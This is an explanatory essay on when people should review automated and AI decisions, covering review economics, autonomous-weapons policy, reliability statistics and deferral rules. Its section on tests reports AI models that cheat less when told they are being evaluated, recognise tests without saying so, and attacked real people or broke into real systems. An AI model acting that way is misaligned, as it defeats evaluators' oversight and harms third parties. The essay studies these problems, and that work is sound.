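| Share of bad actions | Loss from a bad action | Machine alone | Perfect reviewer | Review pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 2% | 20 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 4.99 | 9.99 | 33% |

The last row shows why the argument needs a premise about severe failures. The machine fails less often than in the row above, but each failure does so much harm that even a mediocre reviewer helps. However, people are poor at spotting rare errors, so a reviewer who is right 67% of the time overall may do much worse on the one action in a thousand that matters.

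Real reviewers also don't err equally in both directions. Those who trust a machine too much approve nearly everything. Suppose 2% of actions are bad, each costing 20, and the reviewer catches only 40% of them but blocks just 1% of the good ones. The catches save 0.16 per action on average and the mistaken refusals cost about 0.10, so even this inattentive reviewer saves about 0.06 per action before subtracting wages and the cost of delay. A reviewer who approves everything saves nothing, so paying them is a loss.

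All of this assumes that the organisation knows how often the machine fails, but the case for keeping people involved is about situations where it doesn't. Suppose the share of bad actions could be either 2% or 30%, each bad action loses 20, and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. If the true share is 2%, keeping the reviewer costs about 0.6 per action. If it is 30%, the reviewer saves 4.7. The organisation should keep the reviewer unless it is at least 88% sure that the true share is 2%. These figures are invented, but they show how "until the limits are understood" can mean until the organisation has enough evidence that the remaining doubt no longer justifies the cost of review. It can reach that point without knowing every way the machine could fail.

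### Do people catch enough?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws, official guidance and material about risk-assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence to support any of these approaches.

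This evidence suggests that people introduce new errors as well as failing to catch existing ones. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode a program's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised the number of people in jail. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers who supervised a live face-recognition system believed its matches were right three times as often as they were.

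Zou and colleagues reply that even flawed feedback often contains knowledge of the situation that the AI lacks, and that an agent without any feedback will repeat its own biases. Green's own survey of the evidence offers some support for this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a program that scores reports of neglect. A single answer probably won't cover both the Allegheny staff and the London police. Anyone who relies on reviewers has to measure both the errors they catch and the correct decisions they block.

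The conditions that call for a person can also make the person's job harder. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on when to automate a task. Uncertainty, high stakes and reliance on unwritten expert knowledge all counted in favour of keeping people involved. But as a task gets more complex, people find it harder to identify and correct the machine's errors.

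### False comfort

Green argues that oversight policies reassure officials and the public, who don't realize how weak the reviewers are, so governments adopt programs they would otherwise have rejected. This objection is more serious than the complaint about missed errors, because it means that adding a person can increase the total harm even if that person improves some decisions.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consult it at sentencing because they had discretion to disregard it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences,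 and courts have no reason to use it if it never does.

Green would improve a flawed program or, failing that, not use it. The argument for keeping people usually compares a machine with a reviewer to a machine without one. Green adds the option of no machine, which the argument's premises support at least as well. If a program has unknown and possibly severe failures, and people catch only some of them, that could be a reason to wait before using it.

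Defenders can answer that some failures appear only in real use, so an organisation that refuses to deploy the machine will never learn about them. That seems right for many systems, but it justifies a supervised trial with a planned end and careful records. Most of the policies Green examined require much less. Green would shift the burden onto institutions. Before using a program, an agency would have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval.

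### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents involving automated systems, used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when such a system fails, though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The Tempe case fits this description fairly well because prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, though an operator who was looking at a phone deserved some of the blame.

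Green describes a clearer case, in which Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers who used it. So did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The officers had been careless, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen a technology with known weaknesses on Black faces for a city where most residents are Black. The chief himself had estimated the system's error rate at 96%.

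Zou and colleagues list a legal advantage of keeping a person involved: it is often possible to make the operator or supervisor the responsible party, which simplifies the legal position. This simplifies matters for the company, but it is an improvement for the operator only if they had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should control the decisions for which others hold them responsible, especially when the stakes are high.

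If operators are blamed for a machine's faults, that is a reason to change who is liable for accidents, but not by itself a reason to remove the operators, who may still be preventing some accidents. However, a company that can shift blame to its operators has less reason to find and fix the machine's faults, so keeping people involved under a badly designed arrangement could delay understanding of the machine's limits.

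### Can an organisation put people back?

The premise that removing people is hard to undo gets less attention than the others. Mitchell and her colleagues come closest to defending it when they warn that an agent able to write and run any code might override human control. With more ordinary machines, removal is hard to undo mainly because unused skills fade and experienced staff leave or retire. A hospital that stops training radiologists would need years to replace them. If nobody reviews the cases the machine has closed, the hospital also loses its best way of discovering that it needs radiologists again.

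The case for waiting depends partly on how hard it would be to bring people back, which varies with how an organisation removes them. A clinic could let software close the clearest cases for three months while its radiologists stay on staff and read a random sample of those cases. If the results were bad, the clinic could return to the old arrangement the next morning, so its case for waiting would be much weaker. Reversal is harder where an entire industry drops people at once, or where one competitor's decision forces the others to follow.

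### The price of waiting

Zou and colleagues concede that requiring human input can make a system too slow for some urgent tasks. For most complex work, they think a slight delay is worth a higher success rate, and that an agent can do the routine parts alone and consult a person only at critical points. They answer the objection about expense by arguing that accidents, lawsuits and lost trust may cost far more than a reviewer. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the assumption that the machine makes more or worse errors without a person.

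The question is harder when the machine is already safer than the people it would replace. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and self-driving cars would kill 60, so each year of waiting means 40 more deaths. Suppose also that the cars might have a hidden fault, which another year of supervised testing would reveal. If the cars were released now with that fault, they would kill 500 more people than human drivers would have before engineers corrected it. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 40/540, or about 7%. If the testing finds no fault, the region should release the cars.

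Whether real driverless cars have reached that point depends on their safety record, but the example shows that caution can also cause deaths. Its victims are harder to identify than those of a faulty machine, because nobody can say which of the 100 would have lived. A regulator who approves a faulty car will face an inquiry, but one who delays a good car probably won't, so regulators may tend to wait too long.

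The other worry about waiting is that it may never end. Developers keep updating their machines, and what testers learned about last year's failures may not apply to this year's version. Situations that no tester thought of also keep arising. If "understood" means that no surprises remain, people will have to stay forever.

A more practical standard is that the remaining doubt should be small enough for a stated job in stated conditions. Vara's software met a standard of this kind for mammograms that look clearly normal, though nobody claims to understand everything it might do with other mammograms. An organisation should also say in advance what evidence it would accept. Otherwise, a company that wants to save money can declare the machine understood whenever it likes, and opponents of automation can always ask for one more test.

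### Decisions that belong to people

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if the machine never made a mistake. Their objection doesn't depend on its limits, so testing won't persuade them. Discussing *Loomis*, Green argues that the court should have kept the program away from judges until it improved if the worry was accuracy and fairness, but should have banned such programs from sentencing if it thought no algorithm should affect a person's sentence.

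A useful test is to imagine that the machine has a perfect record. Most patients would probably be happy for software to read their mammograms, because they want to know whether they have cancer. But even if a pollster could predict every election exactly, few people would agree to cancel the vote, because a government gets its authority from being elected. The question is which other decisions resemble elections in this respect.

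One argument for putting a decision in this group concerns responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets in ways nobody could predict, it seems unfair to blame the programmer or the commander. Blaming the machine is pointless because it can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

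Commanders already answer for where shells land. Nobody can recall a shell after firing it, but a commander can predict roughly where it will land. A law could also make commanders answer for everything an autonomous weapon does, but if they could neither foresee nor prevent an attack, the law would create a moral crumple zone. The responsibility argument therefore supports keeping a person involved only if that person has real control over the decision and doesn't merely sign off on it.

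Sparrow's argument also weakens as machines become more predictable, because part of it rests on the same unpredictability that worries Zou and Mitchell. If a commander can reliably foresee what a weapon will attack, it is no longer unfair to blame the commander for the result.

A second argument is about legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that binds others. A judge holds office under the law, listens to the defendant, gives reasons and can show mercy. Green notes that a nearly automatic process may violate due process and human dignity even if it makes no mistakes. A defendant might reasonably accept a long sentence from a judge and resent the same sentence from a computer. Rules that reserve tasks for people already exist in less serious matters. Irons and colleagues mention that most academic publishers forbid authors from having an AI write a paper, although it is technically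 possible.

If a machine sentenced people more accurately and fairly than judges do, insisting on a judge for the sake of legitimacy would keep some people in prison unjustly. Anyone who holds this view has to say how much extra error they would accept. They also have to explain why a tired judge who follows the machine's score gives the defendant any more dignity than the machine would. These difficulties are serious, but they don't show that the view is wrong, and people accept similar drawbacks to keep juries.

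### Autonomous weapons

Governments and companies are now disputing both kinds of argument in the case of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Deciding where and when to activate a weapon may involve enough judgment. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military can develop or use them.

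The directive is also the department's own policy, which the department can change. This helps explain why a contract dispute became so bitter. In July 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused.

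In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different kinds of reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough and the necessary guardrails didn't exist. Anthropic offered to help with research to make the systems more reliable, and said the department had declined.

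The objection to weapons is therefore almost entirely an argument from ignorance. It also has that argument's usual weakness, because the statement includes no standard for how reliable the weapons would need to be. Amodei added that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons couldn't match the critical judgement of trained troops. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 suggest that trained troops don't always exercise that judgement, even when they are present.

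The department said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions or to conduct mass surveillance. As Fortune (2026) noted, the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance". For example, a captain who activates an automatic defence package has in one sense made a targeting decision, but does not decide on each shot. The sides may have been fairly close on what the military should do in 2026, but they were much further apart on who should set the limits.

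Legitimacy also counts in the department's favour on that question. Military officials answer to an elected president and to Congress, but a software company's executives don't. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier doesn't need authority over the army to have the right to refuse a sale. If the supplier knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, its refusal may also be useful evidence.

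The department responded in March by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering its products out of military systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it couldn't punish the company more widely for refusing its terms.

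In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority held that the department had enough grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The rulings are about how far the government may go against a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether a weapon needs a person in the loop.

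Diplomats from the 128 parties to the UN's convention on certain conventional weapons were trying to answer that question in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, as The News International reports in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had pushed to negotiate a treaty within a year.

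The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Russian objections ended the attempt to start treaty negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The countries agreed only to work on an "instrument" that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that they will keep talking until 2028.

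The objection in Stanciuc's title is about responsibility, and making weapons more accurate wouldn't resolve it. But a country that mainly fears malfunctions could support a ban now and drop its support as the weapons improve. Countries with either concern can vote for the same treaty, but they would want different wording. Those concerned about responsibility need a lasting rule about human control, while those that fear malfunctions could accept a ban that lapses once a weapon has passed agreed tests.

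The premise that people can't be brought back once they are removed is also most convincing for weapons. An army whose opponent's weapons react in milliseconds may be unable to put people back in the loop without losing, even if both sides would prefer to have them there, whereas a clinic can bring back its radiologists whatever other clinics do.

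## How can a machine's limits be known?

Before an organisation hands a job to a machine, it needs to check where the machine works, how often and how badly it fails there, and whether it can detect cases unlike those it was tested on. Engineers in safety-critical fields have long divided the problem roughly this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four questions from them: whether a system behaves the same way every time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can detect when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. They add that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, so testers have to measure reliability separately.

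A machine can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. A spam filter makes mistakes every day without hurting anyone, while an autopilot could work for years and then fail and kill everyone on board.

### Where the machine works

A machine's operating conditions are the stated range of situations in which its developers have tested it and its owner allows it to act. For a driverless taxi, they might be a list of streets, a top speed and a ban on driving in snow. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a machine handles in use come to differ from those in its training or tests.

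Suppose a clinic tests its screening software on 10,000 mammograms and then buys a new X-ray machine that produces brighter images. The patients haven't changed, but the software may classify the extra brightness as dense tissue. A radiologist would probably notice the difference within a few scans and adjust.

The software can also become less safe even when the images look the same as before. Suppose it clears 70% of exams without cancer and wrongly clears 5% of those with it. In a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, about 1 in 2,300 cleared exams hides a cancer. If a hospital uses the same software for women who have found a lump, 10% of whom have cancer, about 1 in 127 does. An "all clear" is then 18 times as likely to be wrong, although the software reads scans as accurately as before.

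Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, want developers to report results separately for each class of case, such as people with and without a disease. They also recommend testing on several independent external datasets with many hard cases, and showing how performance differs between cases that resemble the training data and cases that don't.

Only some changes in a machine's surroundings matter. Newer cars may accelerate faster than older ones and come in different colours. A self-driving car must account for the acceleration, because it has to predict when another car will reach a junction. The colours shouldn't matter, although a badly trained vision system might depend on them. Shen and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes distinguishing relevant changes from irrelevant ones and certifying the settings in which an AI system works well. Certification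 is easier for a self-driving taxi, whose owner can restrict it to a fixed area, than for a chatbot whose users can type anything.

### How often it fails

Suppose a machine has made *n* decisions without a failure. If it fails at a constant rate *p*, and the decisions are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, set this chance to 5%:

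(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a machine completes *n* trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a machine with a rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* trials.

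| Clean decisions | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that has made 10,000 decisions without a mistake could still fail 300 times a day if it makes a million decisions daily.

The table's figures also hold only if somebody checked every decision and would have noticed any failure. If reviewers catch only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the 300 becomes 500. Some failures take years to show up, as when a cancer that the software missed grows large enough to feel.

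In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, human driving resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

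One death during the test would raise the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n* without proving that the cars were worse than people. The company would then need about 435 million miles in total with no other deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were about as safe as people. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish how safe the cars were before they went on sale. Companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads, so the taxis' record now matters more than projections for a test fleet.

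### How badly it fails

The same clean record can be enough to justify using a machine for one job but not for another. If a machine has made 10,000 decisions without a failure, and each good decision is worth 10, the case for using it depends on how much a failure would cost. At the upper bound of 0.03% for the failure rate, failures that cost 5,000 each would lose an average of 1.5 per decision, so the machine would still be well worth using. If each failure costs 50,000, the average loss could be as high as 15, and the organisation can't rule out that the machine does more harm than good.

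Severe failures are usually the rarest, so measuring their rate takes the most testing. Testers can get results sooner by counting milder failures. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles. A test fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

This shortcut assumes that a car with few minor accidents will also have few deadly ones. That is roughly true when comparing human drivers, but it may not be when comparing people with machines. A self-driving car might almost never bump into anything in slow traffic but still drive at full speed into an object that its software can't classify.

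### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three counts independent trials, but failures often come in clusters. If a program misreads the images from one brand of scanner, it may fail on hundreds of patients at the hospitals that use that brand and on nobody elsewhere. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each hospital supplies *m* cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes at the same hospital, the effective number of trials is

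*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 cases from each of 100 hospitals and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 cases are worth about 920 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%.

Clustered mistakes also weaken backup systems. If two programs each miss one tumour in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour in one case out of 10,000. If the same companies trained both on similar scans, the true figure could be much closer to one in 100.

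Conditions also change. A fleet's record over 275 million miles of dry roads in Arizona shows very little about how it would drive in snow. Sometimes the machine causes the change. Fraudsters study how a bank's software works and adjust their methods, so last year's record may predict this year's losses poorly.

Software updates are probably the most awkward problem, because a company would replace its cars' software many times during a twelve-year test. If the company counts all the miles driven on older versions, it assumes that no update made anything worse, but if it counts none, it has to start again after every update and may never finish. It could compromise by counting each old mile as, say, a fifth of a mile, which would turn 275 million miles into 55 million. But nobody knows the right fraction, since an update can fix several faults and still introduce a new one.

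Developers can rerun their old tests on every new version. This catches old faults that have come back but can miss new ones in areas the old tests don't cover. Releasing the update to a small share of users first limits the damage from a new fault, but it takes time and won't reveal a very rare one.

### Getting it right every time

Most published scores for AI models measure how often a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measured how consistently 18 models got easy questions right. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each containing four slightly different versions of the same task, and every model attempted every question six times. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

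The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. A stricter measure was the chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row, four times for each version in a family. On that measure the same models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The five models almost never failed a whole family, so they usually had the ability but didn't use it every time.

Models with similar single-try accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure of consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra's own consistency score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning it did before answering. A test result therefore describes a particular model with particular settings, and a company that reduces the reasoning to save money can't assume that the result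 still applies.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it only about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row (0.978¹⁶). It did better because it mostly got the same few questions wrong every time. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking again and comparing the answers can expose mistakes of the second kind, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

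The pattern within families makes it hard to write down operating conditions. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, it usually failed on just one of the four versions and got the other three right on every try. A tester who had seen only those three would have thought the model could do the task. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models did, so asking a second model to check the first wouldn't have helped much.

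These numbers are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they saw, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row.

In a larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on those about images and worst on those about mathematics and symbols, while the models did the reverse. Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. A person who checks a model's description of a photograph may therefore add much more than one who checks its arithmetic.

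### Noticing unfamiliar ground

A machine whose limits are unknown can still be fairly safe if it stops or hands the case to a person when it reaches them. The simplest warning would be an expression of doubt in its answer. When models answered wrongly in the study by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers didn't count how often each model hedged when it was right, so these figures don't show which company's models give the most reliable warnings. If a model hedged on every answer, its hedges wouldn't help anyone tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, matters most when deciding which individual cases to give to a person.

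A separate program can also flag unfamiliar cases by learning what normal inputs and outputs look like. As Shen and colleagues point out, someone has to specify what counts as unusual, and watching many measurements produces many false alarms. If a hospital tracks 100 independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it will get at least one false alarm on 63% of days, and staff may soon stop investigating the alarms.

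Engineers can detect some signs that a machine has reached its limits without extra equipment. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's self-driving car repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg. Uber's engineers could have programmed the car to slow down when this happened, since repeated reclassification suggests that the car is in a situation it can't handle.

### When the machine suspects a test

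Tests are useful only if a machine behaves in them roughly as it will in use. A bridge responds to a test load as it does to ordinary traffic, but recent AI models often notice signs of a test. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网, which cites findings by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

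A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that believes it may behave no differently. But an early experiment suggests that the belief can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the update from 5.1 to 5.2 changed how far testers can trust this kind of test, as well as how often the model cheats.

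Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 10,000 test runs, but in 96% of them it considers that it may be in a test. If only the other 400 runs are evidence of how it will behave in use, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour at 0.75%, rather than the 0.03% that all 10,000 runs would give. The 0.75% bound is too high if the model would have behaved the same without suspecting a test, and too low if it also recognised some of the 400 runs as tests without mentioning it.

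Models seem to recognise tests without saying so. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that researchers examined the internal activity of an earlier Mythos model and found that it recognised tests without showing this in its written reasoning. Anthropic has used similar methods in its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether such choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because nobody can correct the test results without that information.

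A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

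In four other incidents, the testers themselves were wrong about the test conditions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. It then scanned about 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

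A useful failure rate would count only the runs in which the model had a chance to break into something. Anthropic deliberately searched widely, and many of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no such chance, so the four incidents don't establish a failure rate of about one in 120 million. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts also risks dependent failures, since the reviewer may overlook whatever the original model got wrong.

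Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, since a model may behave well partly because it suspects it is being tested. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a problem even when the model appears to think the situation isn't real. This seems right, because the model is so often wrong about what is real.

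### Does a good record need an explanation?

If tests can mislead, researchers might look inside the machine instead. Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity produces its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into parts and explain how the parts work together. In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved towards work that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

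Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into readable text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitors, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence. They can offer clues about what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, but they can't yet show that it has no undiscovered harmful tendencies.

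The need for these tools is growing because written reasoning has become a less complete guide to what a model is doing. The AI Security Institute estimated how long a strong student would need for the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any steps. The estimate was about six minutes for earlier models and about 40 for GPT-6 Astra, 凤凰网 reports. The institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

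Some people think nobody needs to see inside a machine if its record is good enough. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019, pointing out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it reduces pain. Hospitals also hire radiologists based on their exams and experience, without knowing how their brains recognise a tumour. Demanding an explanation could mean choosing a less accurate program because people find it easier to follow, which would harm patients.

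A well-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. One system learned readable rules from hospital records, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read it, so the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients.

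More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was correct for every patient who had received intensive care. A trial that acted on the model's advice might have exposed it, but with some harm to the patients. Reading a single rule exposed it without harming anyone. A partial explanation can therefore be useful even to teams that have given up on a complete one.

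Aspirin is also an unusually easy case. The drug doesn't change from month to month, human bodies change very slowly, and a tablet works the same way in a clinical trial as outside one. AI models are updated often, people use them for new tasks, and some can recognise tests and may behave differently during them. A measured record is probably enough for a program that does a narrow job under stable conditions, when staff can check its results and its failures are not catastrophic. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose agent, especially if the worst failures are too rare to appear in any practical test.

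Mathematical proof offers a third kind of evidence for some systems. In formal verification, engineers prove that a model of the system always has a stated property, such as never opening two valves at once. The proof covers every case, including ones that testers would never reach. Shen and colleagues note that engineers widely use formal verification in safety-critical systems and that researchers are trying to extend it to neural networks. But someone has to state the property precisely, and "never steer into a pedestrian" depends on recognising pedestrians, which nobody knows how to specify.

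A tool that turns a model's internal activity into text also needs a track record, because the text may be plausible but wrong. Researchers can estimate how often the tool misses a fault by planting known faults in models and checking whether it reveals them. If it finds the fault in all 100 models tested, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 3% of such faults, and it might miss a much larger share of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

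## Which single decisions should go to a person?

If a machine is reliable on most cases but poor on the rest, an organisation can keep people only for the cases it handles poorly. A clinic does this when software clears the mammograms that are clearly normal and radiologists read the others. Handing a single case to a person is called deferral, and it depends on identifying which cases to hand over before anyone knows the right answer.

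Much software cannot decline a case. As a radiologist complains in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, "The software will never say that it doesn’t know."

### The cost of asking

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, added "reject" to their possible answers. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out Chow's rule that a machine should answer only if its confidence is high enough, with the threshold depending on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to Chow's work in 1957.

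In the basic version, every rejection has the same fixed cost. But the person who takes over can also be wrong, so a fuller rule has to include their mistakes. Let *p* be the machine's chance of error on a case, *h* the person's chance of error on the same case, *L* the loss from an error, and *c* the cost of review. If the machine decides, the expected loss is *pL*. If the person decides, it is *hL* + *c*. The machine should therefore hand over the case when *pL* > *hL* + *c*, or, dividing by *L*, when

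*p* > *h* + *c*/*L*

Suppose an error costs 200, the person is wrong 5% of the time, and a review costs 2. The case should go to the person if the machine's chance of error is above 5% + 2/200, or 6%. If waiting for the person also does harm worth 8, the cost of review rises to 10 and the threshold to 10%. Time pressure therefore leaves more cases to the machine, even though the person is as accurate as before.

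| Case | Machine's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of review | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4% | 5% | 2 | 6% | Machine |
| Doubtful | 9% | 5% | 2 | 6% | Person |
| Doubtful and urgent | 9% | 5% | 10 | 10% | Machine |
| Doubtful, and hard for the person too | 9% | 12% | 2 | 13% | Machine |

A machine can select which cases to send to a person without an exact estimate of its chance of error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a program that answers whenever its confidence is above 80%. It answers at both 88% and 96%, so an error in the estimate matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

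### Where the person does better

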